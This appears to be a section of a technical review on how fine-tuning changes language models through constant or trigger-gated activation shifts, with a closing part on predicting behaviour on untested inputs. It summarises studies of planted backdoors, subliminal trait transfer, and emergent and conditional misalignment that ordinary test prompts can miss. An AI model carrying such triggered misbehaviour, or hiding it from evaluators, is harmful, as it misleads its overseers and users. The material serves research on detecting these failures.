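Gemma's default "No" about injected vectors came mainly from post-training. Fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples can also add behaviour that seems to depend on context. For instance, a model fine-tuned on recipes in which only the fish dishes are poisonous may give harmful advice about a fishing trip but sensible advice about a road trip. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a condition for giving harmful advice, such as "anything to do with the sea", or it may have added the same shift on every input, which the rest of the model turns into harmful advice only in some contexts.

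This is easier to test for fine-tuning than for components that developed during pre-training, because the researcher still has the earlier model and can subtract its activations from the fine-tuned model's.

### What an adapter adds

Most of the experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). A layer with the weight matrix W turns its input z into Wz. Full fine-tuning changes every number in W, whereas LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

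output = W·z + s·B·A·z.

Here s is a fixed scale. The matrix A reduces z to r numbers, where r is the adapter's *rank* and is small, and B turns those numbers into a vector of the layer's output size. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has 512,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. The term s·B·A·z is the adapter's own output, the a(x) of the earlier formulas, and a researcher can record it at every token.

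A rank-1 adapter always writes along a single direction, and the input determines only how much it writes. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The adapter is tonic if the weight is about the same everywhere and gated if the weight stays near zero until a cue appears. LoRA has no bias term, so it can write a constant only if its input contains something that is always present.

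To find out whether training has produced an adapter that applies a constant shift or one that responds to a learned condition, the researcher records the adapter's output on text related to the training data and on unrelated text. The researcher then replaces the adapter with one fixed vector and checks which behaviours remain. In the table, the fixed vector is the adapter's output when the cue is present.

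| What the adapter learned | Its output without / with the cue | Behaviour after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output, constant effect | Same / same | Appears everywhere, as before |
| Constant output, context-dependent reader | Same / same | Still appears only with the cue |
| Gated output, constant reader | Near zero / large | Now appears without the cue too |

### Forty vectors and one direction

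*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) applied this test to Gemma 3 12B, in cases where a fine-tuned model infers something that none of its training examples states. In the Functions task, the model is trained on inputs and outputs of a Python function hidden behind a six-letter codename, and must later describe the function. In Locations, it is trained on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and must later name the city. In Risky/Safe Behavior, it is trained to always pick the risky option (or always the safe one) and must later identify its own attitude to risk. Risk Backdoor is the same except that the model is trained to pick the risky option only when the prompt contains a trigger. It must later report that it has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger.

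They trained rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward blocks, either in every layer or in only one. Except on the backdoor task, the best single-layer adapter matched or beat adapters in every layer. On Functions and Locations, adapters in every layer scored almost nothing on the later questions, probably because they overfitted the training examples. Adapting a single layer also makes it much easier to see what training has added.

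The researchers then recorded the adapter's output at 40 token positions, the last 20 of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about naval history. The absolute cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Across the 780 pairs of outputs, it was almost always close to 1, on both related and unrelated text. The comparison did not include Risk Backdoor.

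A shared direction does not prove that an adapter's output is constant, because cosine similarity ignores length. If an adapter wrote 5 units along one direction when a cue is present and 0.1 units otherwise, every pair of outputs would have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the output is fifty times larger with the cue. Taking the absolute value also hides the sign. If the adapter wrote +3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half, every pair would still score 1, but the average output would be zero. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the adapter "(conditionally)" adds a vector along a single direction.

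The claim that the adapter acts like a constant therefore depends on the replacement test. The researchers extracted a direction from the adapter's outputs, either by averaging them or by taking their first principal component (the direction of greatest variation). They scaled it to the adapter's average output along that direction and used the result as a fixed vector. On Functions, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

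Wang and colleagues also trained fixed vectors from scratch, with no adapter in the model. These did at least as well as the adapters on all three tasks without a backdoor. For Risky/Safe Behavior, they added the vector at the last token before the answer on every prompt, so this is the clearest case of a constant shift. For Functions and Locations, they added it only at the tokens of the codename. In the earlier notation, they trained g and set T(x) by hand. The vectors for these two tasks show that a single vector can represent "the function is 3x + 2", but not that the model could work without a rule for where to add it.

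A trained vector also provides different evidence from an extracted one. Repeating the training for the same function with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. Many different constants can evidently produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works does not prove that the adapter used it.

The two kinds of vector can differ greatly, as Meral and colleagues found in image generators tuned with reinforcement learning. In a model tuned to draw requested words correctly, adding the average change in activations recovered 21.5 percent of the improvement. Fixed vectors fitted to reproduce the tuned model's predictions recovered 94.4 percent, and almost all of that gain came from the component at right angles to the average change. A researcher who tried only the average would have wrongly concluded that the improvement needed input-dependent changes.

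### A backdoor from a vector that is always present

A single constant vector was enough to solve Risk Backdoor, even though the task requires the model to behave differently with and without the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained the vector, added it at the last token of every prompt, and got about 100 percent accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. The vector was the same whether or not the trigger was present, so the condition had to come from the rest of the model.

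They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to. The trigger's tokens may already carry information related to risk, which the unmodified model does not use at the last token's position. The vector alters the last token's queries so that they match the trigger's keys, and attention then copies the information to the last token. If the trigger is absent, the altered queries have no matching keys.

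An example with invented attention scores shows how this could work. Suppose the sink scores 5, the trigger scores 1 and ten other positions score 0 each. The trigger then gets 1.7 percent of the attention. If the vector raises only the trigger's score, from 1 to 7, the trigger's share rises to 87 percent. In a prompt with the same ten other positions but no trigger, the sink gets 94 percent with or without the vector. The vector would be the same in both prompts, but its effect on attention would depend on whether the trigger is present.

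To test the idea, the researchers ran the model with the vector but replaced the last token's queries with those from the original model, from a chosen layer onward. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the backdoor stopped working, so the changed queries are necessary. But the experiment restored every query at that position, so it doesn't show that the changed queries match the trigger, or that the trigger's value vectors carry information about risk. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Replacing only the value vectors at the trigger's position, while leaving the attention unchanged, would test whether those vectors carry that information.

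The vector failed the out-of-distribution test. The model scored lower when asked about its own backdoor than it had before any training. The adapters failed too, so the comparison cannot show whether an adapter learns something in this case that a vector can't. The 100 percent figure comes from prompts built like the training prompts, and the exact limits of the condition are unknown.

Meral and colleagues have stronger evidence for this kind of division of labour, though in a different type of model. They used the same vectors for every prompt, yet the pictures improved in ways specific to each prompt. In one image generator, they gave the parts that draw the picture the prompt's keys and values from the unmodified model and changed nothing else. This removed most of the improvement, as it did in the models tuned with reinforcement learning. The constant shift works by changing what attention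 reads from the text, and the frozen model supplies everything particular to the prompt.

### Where a single vector falls short

Later work has tested how widely the constant-shift explanation applies, mostly on *subliminal learning*. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" copy of the same model on those lists, and the student starts to prefer owls too.

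Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns one vector. They averaged the change that fine-tuning made to the residual stream and added this average to the original model, which then expressed the trait much more often. When they replaced the student's activity along that direction with the original model's, more than half of the trait disappeared. The vector is therefore a large part of the mechanism, but other mechanisms may also contribute. The transfer occurred only with low-rank training, so the simplicity of the result may be partly due to the adapter. However, a constant can also work without low-rank training. Meral and colleagues used fixed vectors to recover 96.3 and 89.8 percent of the gains in two models that had undergone full fine-tuning.

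Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a constant shift in only some students. If the teacher's preference for an animal came from a steering vector, the student's adapter added a similar vector, most clearly at the layer where they had steered the teacher. If the preference came from an instruction in the prompt, the adapter's average output hardly resembled the animal's vector at any layer. This doesn't rule out a constant shift, because they built the animal's vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", and the student could have learned a different vector. But they also trained fixed vectors directly on numbers generated by the prompted teachers, and those vectors failed to transfer the preference reliably. They tried this at one layer in each of two models, neither of which Blank and colleagues used for their main experiments, so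 the conflict between the two papers may be due to the model or the layer.

A fixed vector can also match an adapter on familiar inputs but do worse on unfamiliar ones. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network from four whole numbers, then trained a student model on unrelated text from the teacher. They also trained a steering vector directly on the prediction task. The table gives the share of the variation in the network's outputs that each explained. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

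| Inputs | Student | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| The same numbers written as words | 0.16 | −0.13 |

Judged by the first row alone, the vector would seem to replace the adapter fully, so the replacement test also needs inputs from outside the training distribution. These results don't rule out every constant shift, because the researchers added the vector in only one layer and at one token, and trained it on different data from the student.

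*Beyond Owls* also covers a learned backdoor. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, and the student was trained only on the teacher's number sequences. The student then answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The rate was 20.2 percent for women's names that were not in the teacher's training data, so the student had learned the category rather than specific names. In another version, the researchers made the teacher with a steering vector instead of an adapter, and the student answered in French on 17.0 percent of prompts with women's names and on no others. If they added that vector on every prompt, this is a second case in which a constant shift produced triggered behaviour.

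### Traces on unrelated text

A constant shift should be visible even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such a shift in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

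When the researchers translated the averages into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the average to a model that had learned false facts about baking made it write about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. A language model with access to these results identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent when it could only ask 50 questions in a chat window.

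A large average does not establish a constant shift, because the output could still vary a lot. Minder and colleagues therefore took three fine-tuned models and replaced each one's activity along the average difference with the original model's activity. Prediction on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three. Prediction on ordinary text improved in two and became slightly worse in the third, by about as much as when they replaced activity along random directions. In the two models that improved, the shift is thus present on ordinary text and harms prediction there, as one would expect if the model never learned to switch it off.

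Their explanation is that all the fine-tuning examples share a theme. A model that represents the theme all the time predicts those examples better, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so elsewhere. Mixing in ordinary text adds that penalty. One sample of web text for every ten fine-tuning examples already weakened the traces considerably, and with two for every one, steering with the average difference had almost no effect. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Using fewer fine-tuning examples similarly weakened both the traces and the learning, while removing the theme's direction during training helped little. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left almost no trace, so these constant shifts may be typical of narrow experiments rather than of fine-tuning in general.

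### When fine-tuning changes the reader

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without adding a new signal. Reasoning models often *backtrack*, meaning they stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was fine-tuned from.

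They ran both models on the same written solutions and recorded the residual stream in layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all positions to get a vector. The two vectors were similar (cosine 0.74). Adding either one to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding them to the base model's did not have this effect.

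The signal is therefore present in both models, but only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. In the earlier notation, a(x) is roughly the same before and after fine-tuning, while w(x) has risen from about zero. A researcher looking in layer 10 for something fine-tuning added could easily miss the change. The vector does not directly raise the logit of "wait", so its effect must depend partly on later layers.

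Ward and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. The direction is active on many tokens where the model does not backtrack, and inactive on some where it does. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and even random noise raised the number of "waits" somewhat. They suspect the model combines several such signals.

### Is narrowly trained misbehaviour constant or conditional?

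*Emergent misalignment* shows most clearly why the question matters in practice. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start to praise dictators or recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. Ordinary test questions should reveal this behaviour if its cause is a constant shift, but they might not if it depends on a learned condition.

Several results support the idea of a constant shift. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a steering vector to Qwen3.5-27B causes broad misalignment without fine-tuning that model. Moderate steering strength had the greatest effect, since stronger steering made the text incoherent. Vectors in layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect.

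*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied directions that already existed in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf ran the model on the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, then took the main directions in which its activations differed. Adding activity along these directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, the blocking also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the misalignment may have disappeared because the model had no narrow behaviour to generalise from. The experiment shows that the model needs these directions, but it doesn't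 show that their activity is the same on every input.

The evidence for learned conditions comes mainly from matched prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

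The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed with ordinary helpful chat. With 20 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When it was asked to answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3 percent were misaligned. When the model was instead trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful examples, the rate with the Python format was much lower, at 0.41 percent, but still about ten times the rate without it.

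Mixing in other data also removed the constant traces in the experiments by Minder and colleagues. If every example is bad, a shift that is always on does not raise the training loss, but once the data include good examples, the model gets a lower loss by limiting the bad behaviour to the contexts where it occurred. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, created this contrast deliberately with 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The malicious trait stayed near its original level until the trigger appeared, much as the Latin phrase planted in Gaperon-8B did not affect English prompts until someone typed it.

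The learned condition can depend more on a prompt's wording than on its meaning. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the training instruction, they did so nearly every time, and some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness with an invented word that marked quarantined data. Prompts that negated the training instruction often still triggered the bad behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely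 between training runs.

All of this evidence for learned conditions comes from models' answers, and the backdoor of Wang and colleagues shows that a constant vector can produce triggered answers. If a model misbehaves only on fishing trips, its adapter's output might change with the context, or the output might be constant and the rest of the model might respond to it differently in different contexts. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning an open model on the fish recipes with an adapter, recording the adapter's output on the road-trip and fishing-trip questions, and then replacing that output with its fishing-trip average on both. If the road-trip answers turned harmful, the condition would lie in the adapter's output. If they stayed harmless and the fishing-trip answers stayed harmful, it would lie in how the rest of the model responds to that output.

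The condition may also be a matter of degree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same models showed almost no such trend before fine-tuning (−0.07). The researchers reported the best layer for each combination, which somewhat overstates the trend, but the pattern held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the activation shifts on training and test prompts were moderately to highly similar, and more similar for prompts whose original activations overlapped more. That suggests a shared shift that varies with the prompt, somewhere between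 a constant shift and one that is either on or off.

A constant that explains one fine-tuned model may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice became less misaligned when its own direction was removed, but more misaligned when the insecure-code direction was removed.

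## Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike those tested

Researchers usually study a component to predict what a model will do with prompts nobody has tried. The earlier formula, effect = w(x)·(b + g·T(x)), leads to different predictions about such prompts in the four cases.

Suppose a chatbot has a component that adds 2 to the logit of a safety warning on every question about medicines in a test set. The developer wants to know what the component does when users ask about medicines in slang, or ask about something else.

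| Case | Component's output on new inputs | Where the warning gets its boost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output, constant effect | Unchanged | On every input, including questions about cakes |
| Constant output, context-dependent reader | Unchanged | Wherever the reader responds |
| Gated output | Large if the trigger is present, otherwise near its resting value | Wherever the trigger is present, whatever the topic |
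| Default-on output | Unchanged unless a releasing signal is present | On every input without the releasing signal |

If the component is gated and its trigger is a list of drug names, the boost disappears when a user writes "benzos" instead of a name on the list. The component also responds to irrelevant mentions of a listed drug, such as a crossword clue that mentions aspirin. If the component is always on but a later component uses its output only in some contexts, both failures can still occur, because this reader has its own trigger. The developer then has to look for the condition in the reader, since the first component's output is the same whether or not the reader fails. Fine-tuning could also give a constant output a new effect just by changing a reader, because every later component has access to that output.

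A default-on component stays active when the evidence that normally switches it off is missing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a known name turn off the "can't answer" features. If a user misspells a famous name so badly that the known-name features don't activate, we would expect the model to decline to answer, even though it can answer the same question when the name is spelled correctly.

The average effect can change as well. If the reading strength w is constant, and the condition holds on a share q of the test inputs and a share q′ of the new ones, then

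change in average effect = w·g·(q′ − q).

For the gated component, g is 2. If every test question contained the trigger but only 1 percent of real prompts do, the average boost falls from 2 in testing to 0.02 on real prompts. For the default-on component, g is −2. If no test question contained the releasing signal but 30 percent of real prompts do, the average boost falls from 2 to 1.4. For a constant component with a constant reader, the average doesn't change.

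Misclassifying a component leads to predictable failures. A developer who thinks a gated component is constant will rely on its warning for inputs where the component is inactive. If they think a constant component is gated, they might use its activity to detect medical questions, and it would flag every input. If a component is on by default but seems constant, its warning will disappear whenever another signal turns the component off at the wrong time. The same kind of failure led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. A developer who believes that drug names turn on a default-on component will be surprised to see its warning on inputs about cakes.

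These predictions assume that b, g and the limits of T(x) stay the same on the new inputs, which may not be true. For example, the head that links the two halves of a year stops doing so after 1986. A developer can record a component's output on real traffic without knowing the correct answers, and so check whether the component still behaves as predicted before judging any of the model's answers.

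### What silence on a test set establishes

If a component fires on a share p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the firing rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a component never fires in n inputs, the 95 percent upper bound on its firing rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 inputs without a firing, the rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or 300 firings per million inputs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million inputs without a firing.

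The inputs have to be independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If the trigger is a property of whole documents, such as their language, then 10,000 tokens from 20 documents provide little more evidence than 20 independent inputs would, and the upper bound is about 14 percent.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. If no input is more than k times as likely in a new distribution as in the old one, the firing rate can be at most k times as high, so with k = 100, the bound of 0.03 percent becomes 3 percent. But if the new distribution contains inputs that the old one could never produce, no k is large enough and the bound doesn't carry over.

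A count of zero may also mean that the test could not have detected a firing. Quirke guards against this when testing whether an added direction changes a model's answer. He accepts a zero rate as evidence only if the model could solve enough of the problems beforehand and the added direction measurably changed its output. A comparable check for a component's activity would be to include a few inputs known to activate it.

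### A detector that missed every case it was meant to catch

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a hand-built gate that failed on new inputs. The model was a small transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answered questions about cause and effect in artificial "worlds". In some worlds, a hidden factor made the correlation between two quantities misleading. The model's answers followed the correlation, although a classifier could read the causal structure from its residual stream. Xun designed an intervention to correct these answers and trained a detector to switch it on only where needed.

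During calibration, the detector never fired on validation worlds that needed no correction, and it fired on half of those that did. On new worlds, it fired on none of the 2,400 answers that needed correction and on about 7 percent of the answers that did not. Xun concludes that the detector had learned what the unusual calibration worlds looked like instead of what made a correction necessary.

The calibration set had only 40 worlds, with eight in each validation split. Even if all eight had needed no correction, zero firings would be compatible with a firing rate of up to 31 percent, so the 7 percent should not have been surprising. The 2,400 answers also came from just 50 worlds. If answers within a world are closely related, the upper bound on the detector's firing rate in such worlds is closer to 6 percent than to the 0.125 percent that 2,400 independent answers would give.

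Xun first logged that the intervention disturbed the model's behaviour without helping, but the records for individual answers showed that it had never run on the cases that needed it. Xun therefore recommends reporting how often a gate fires on the inputs it is meant for, alongside the usual results.

A better detector would not have been enough in this case. When Xun removed the gate and applied the intervention to every prompt, the constant pull towards the misleading answer fell from 0.382 to 0.264, still far above the target of 0.08. Checking only the gate or only the intervention would have revealed just one of the two problems. The experiment covers one small model on an artificial task, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

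### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, but would still occur when millions of people use a model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two or four layers on random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish text or Python code. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times per source, and chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero.

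One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its probability in the new distribution, then

P(rare output) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the output occurs, otherwise 0].

Suppose one in ten inputs drawn from q produces the output, and each input that does is a million times as likely under q as under p. Each occurrence then counts as one millionth, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in 10 million.

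Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusts the probability of each token separately, according to how much it raises the target's logit. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the model's activations on ordinary samples instead of searching for inputs that produce the output. The best version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. This version did worse than importance sampling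 but better than fitting a bell curve to the logits, which barely improved on guessing the same value for every token.

Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Activation extrapolation also has a weakness when the output depends on a gated component. If the trigger never appears in the sample, the recorded activations include the component's resting output b but not g, so recombining them cannot reproduce what the component writes when it switches on. The method is better suited to outputs that depend on an unusually large value of a quantity that always varies.

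The best estimator also depends on which errors matter. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the researcher choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

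They also propose an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages:

P(rare event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

Nine stages with a probability of 10 percent each multiply to a probability of one in a billion, although no single stage is rare. The estimator searches over activations instead of text and uses a fitted description of which activations are plausible, so errors in that description carry over to the estimate. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, it did better than the older extrapolation method in the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two were nearly tied in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

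These results all come from small models and single-token outputs, so the methods are far from estimating how often a deployed model will carry out a harmful plan. The estimates also apply only to the input distribution the researcher specifies. Wu and Hilton suggest making this distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. A behaviour that appears only in deployment would then have a small probability instead of none.

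### Predicting correctness from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when the model will be right. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways. For example, in a task where the model must say whether an item's price lies within a given range, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

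For each task, the researchers located the part of the residual stream that carries a key intermediate result. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies this part from the model's run on a new prompt into its runs on several prompts it has already answered correctly. If those runs then give the answer that the copied result implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

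The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best version's score.

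| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| "Mary and John", names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

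Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Results on the original prompts would not have predicted this. On the price task, for example, the probe scored higher before the currency changed, at 0.955 compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers only in the original prompts.

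This is the best evidence here that causal knowledge helps on unfamiliar inputs, but the test was favourable because the changes affected only the background and left the task the same. On the original MMLU questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence. The method also requires running the model on each new prompt, so a developer can use it to flag a doubtful answer but not to predict which kinds of prompt will fail.

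A component with a constant output would not help predict whether an answer is right, however important the component is, because its output is the same for right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found something similar in early layers. Some intermediate results there strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them correctly in either case.

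### Predicting a rule before seeing new inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used only familiar inputs to predict how models would behave on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so each model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

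In some models, certain heads attended differently to positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Yet when the researchers ablated these heads, they found that some types of head worked against the rule. The heads therefore indicated what a model had learned, even when they did not implement it.

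The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, so an ablation on the test set is weak evidence of how much a component will matter elsewhere. The attention patterns were more stable, and 77 percent of the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings also did so on new ones.

A few one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They could not have been relying on this shortcut on familiar strings, where they scored at least 99 percent, because it would have misjudged half of the badly formed ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut came from a circuit left over from early training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar data. If so, the circuit was on by default, and testing on more familiar strings would not have revealed it, because every one of them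 contained the signal that switched it off.

### A known circuit on changed prompts

Even a well-studied mechanism can give the wrong prediction. The usual account of the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small is that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds sentences that repeat the correct name as well. For example, it adds "Mary was happy" to a prompt that ends with "John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The usual account gives no clear answer when both names appear twice, and it predicts the wrong name when the correct one appears three times.

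The table shows the correct name's lead over the other name, in logits, for the full model and for the known circuit alone.

| Times the correct name appears | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still preferred the correct name in both new versions. The circuit did even better than the model, which suggests that something was wrong with the test. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values. In the original prompts only the wrong name is repeated, so the circuit had a connection for detecting that repetition but none for a repetition of the correct name. The replacement therefore in effect fixed which name the circuit would rule out. In the full model, several of the circuit's heads divide their attention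 about equally between the two repeated names.

When the researchers searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 components with 10 or 20 extra connections. These circuits reproduced 77 and 78 percent of the model's lead. It was therefore correct to predict that the same heads would take part, but wrong to predict that the model would fail. The model also did better when the correct name came first, an effect the original account gave no reason to test for.

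### When a simpler description stops working

Every description of a component omits something, and the omission may matter only on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the keys and queries in the second layer by keeping only the directions in which they varied most.

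The simplified model, with as few as four directions, matched the original's predictions nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to generalise much worse than it did.

Another simplification made the opposite error. It replaced each attention pattern with one that put all the attention on the best-matching position. This worked well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. Describing a graded gate as an on-off switch could hide errors in the same way, because a graded gate lets some attention leak to the wrong positions.

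Similar gaps appeared in models trained to complete Java code. When one head that helps to copy earlier words was simplified, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75 percent of the time in Java and as little as 61 percent in other programming languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so not every change in the inputs causes a problem.

Simplifying a model based on variance is especially risky for gated components. A component that is inactive throughout the sample has no variance there, so the simplified model would leave it out and still match the original perfectly on that sample.

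*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works as well on a second version as the circuit found on that second version. It counts a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeds the variation from resampling the test data. A circuit can transfer from one version to another but not back, so testing one direction doesn't show that both versions use the same mechanism.

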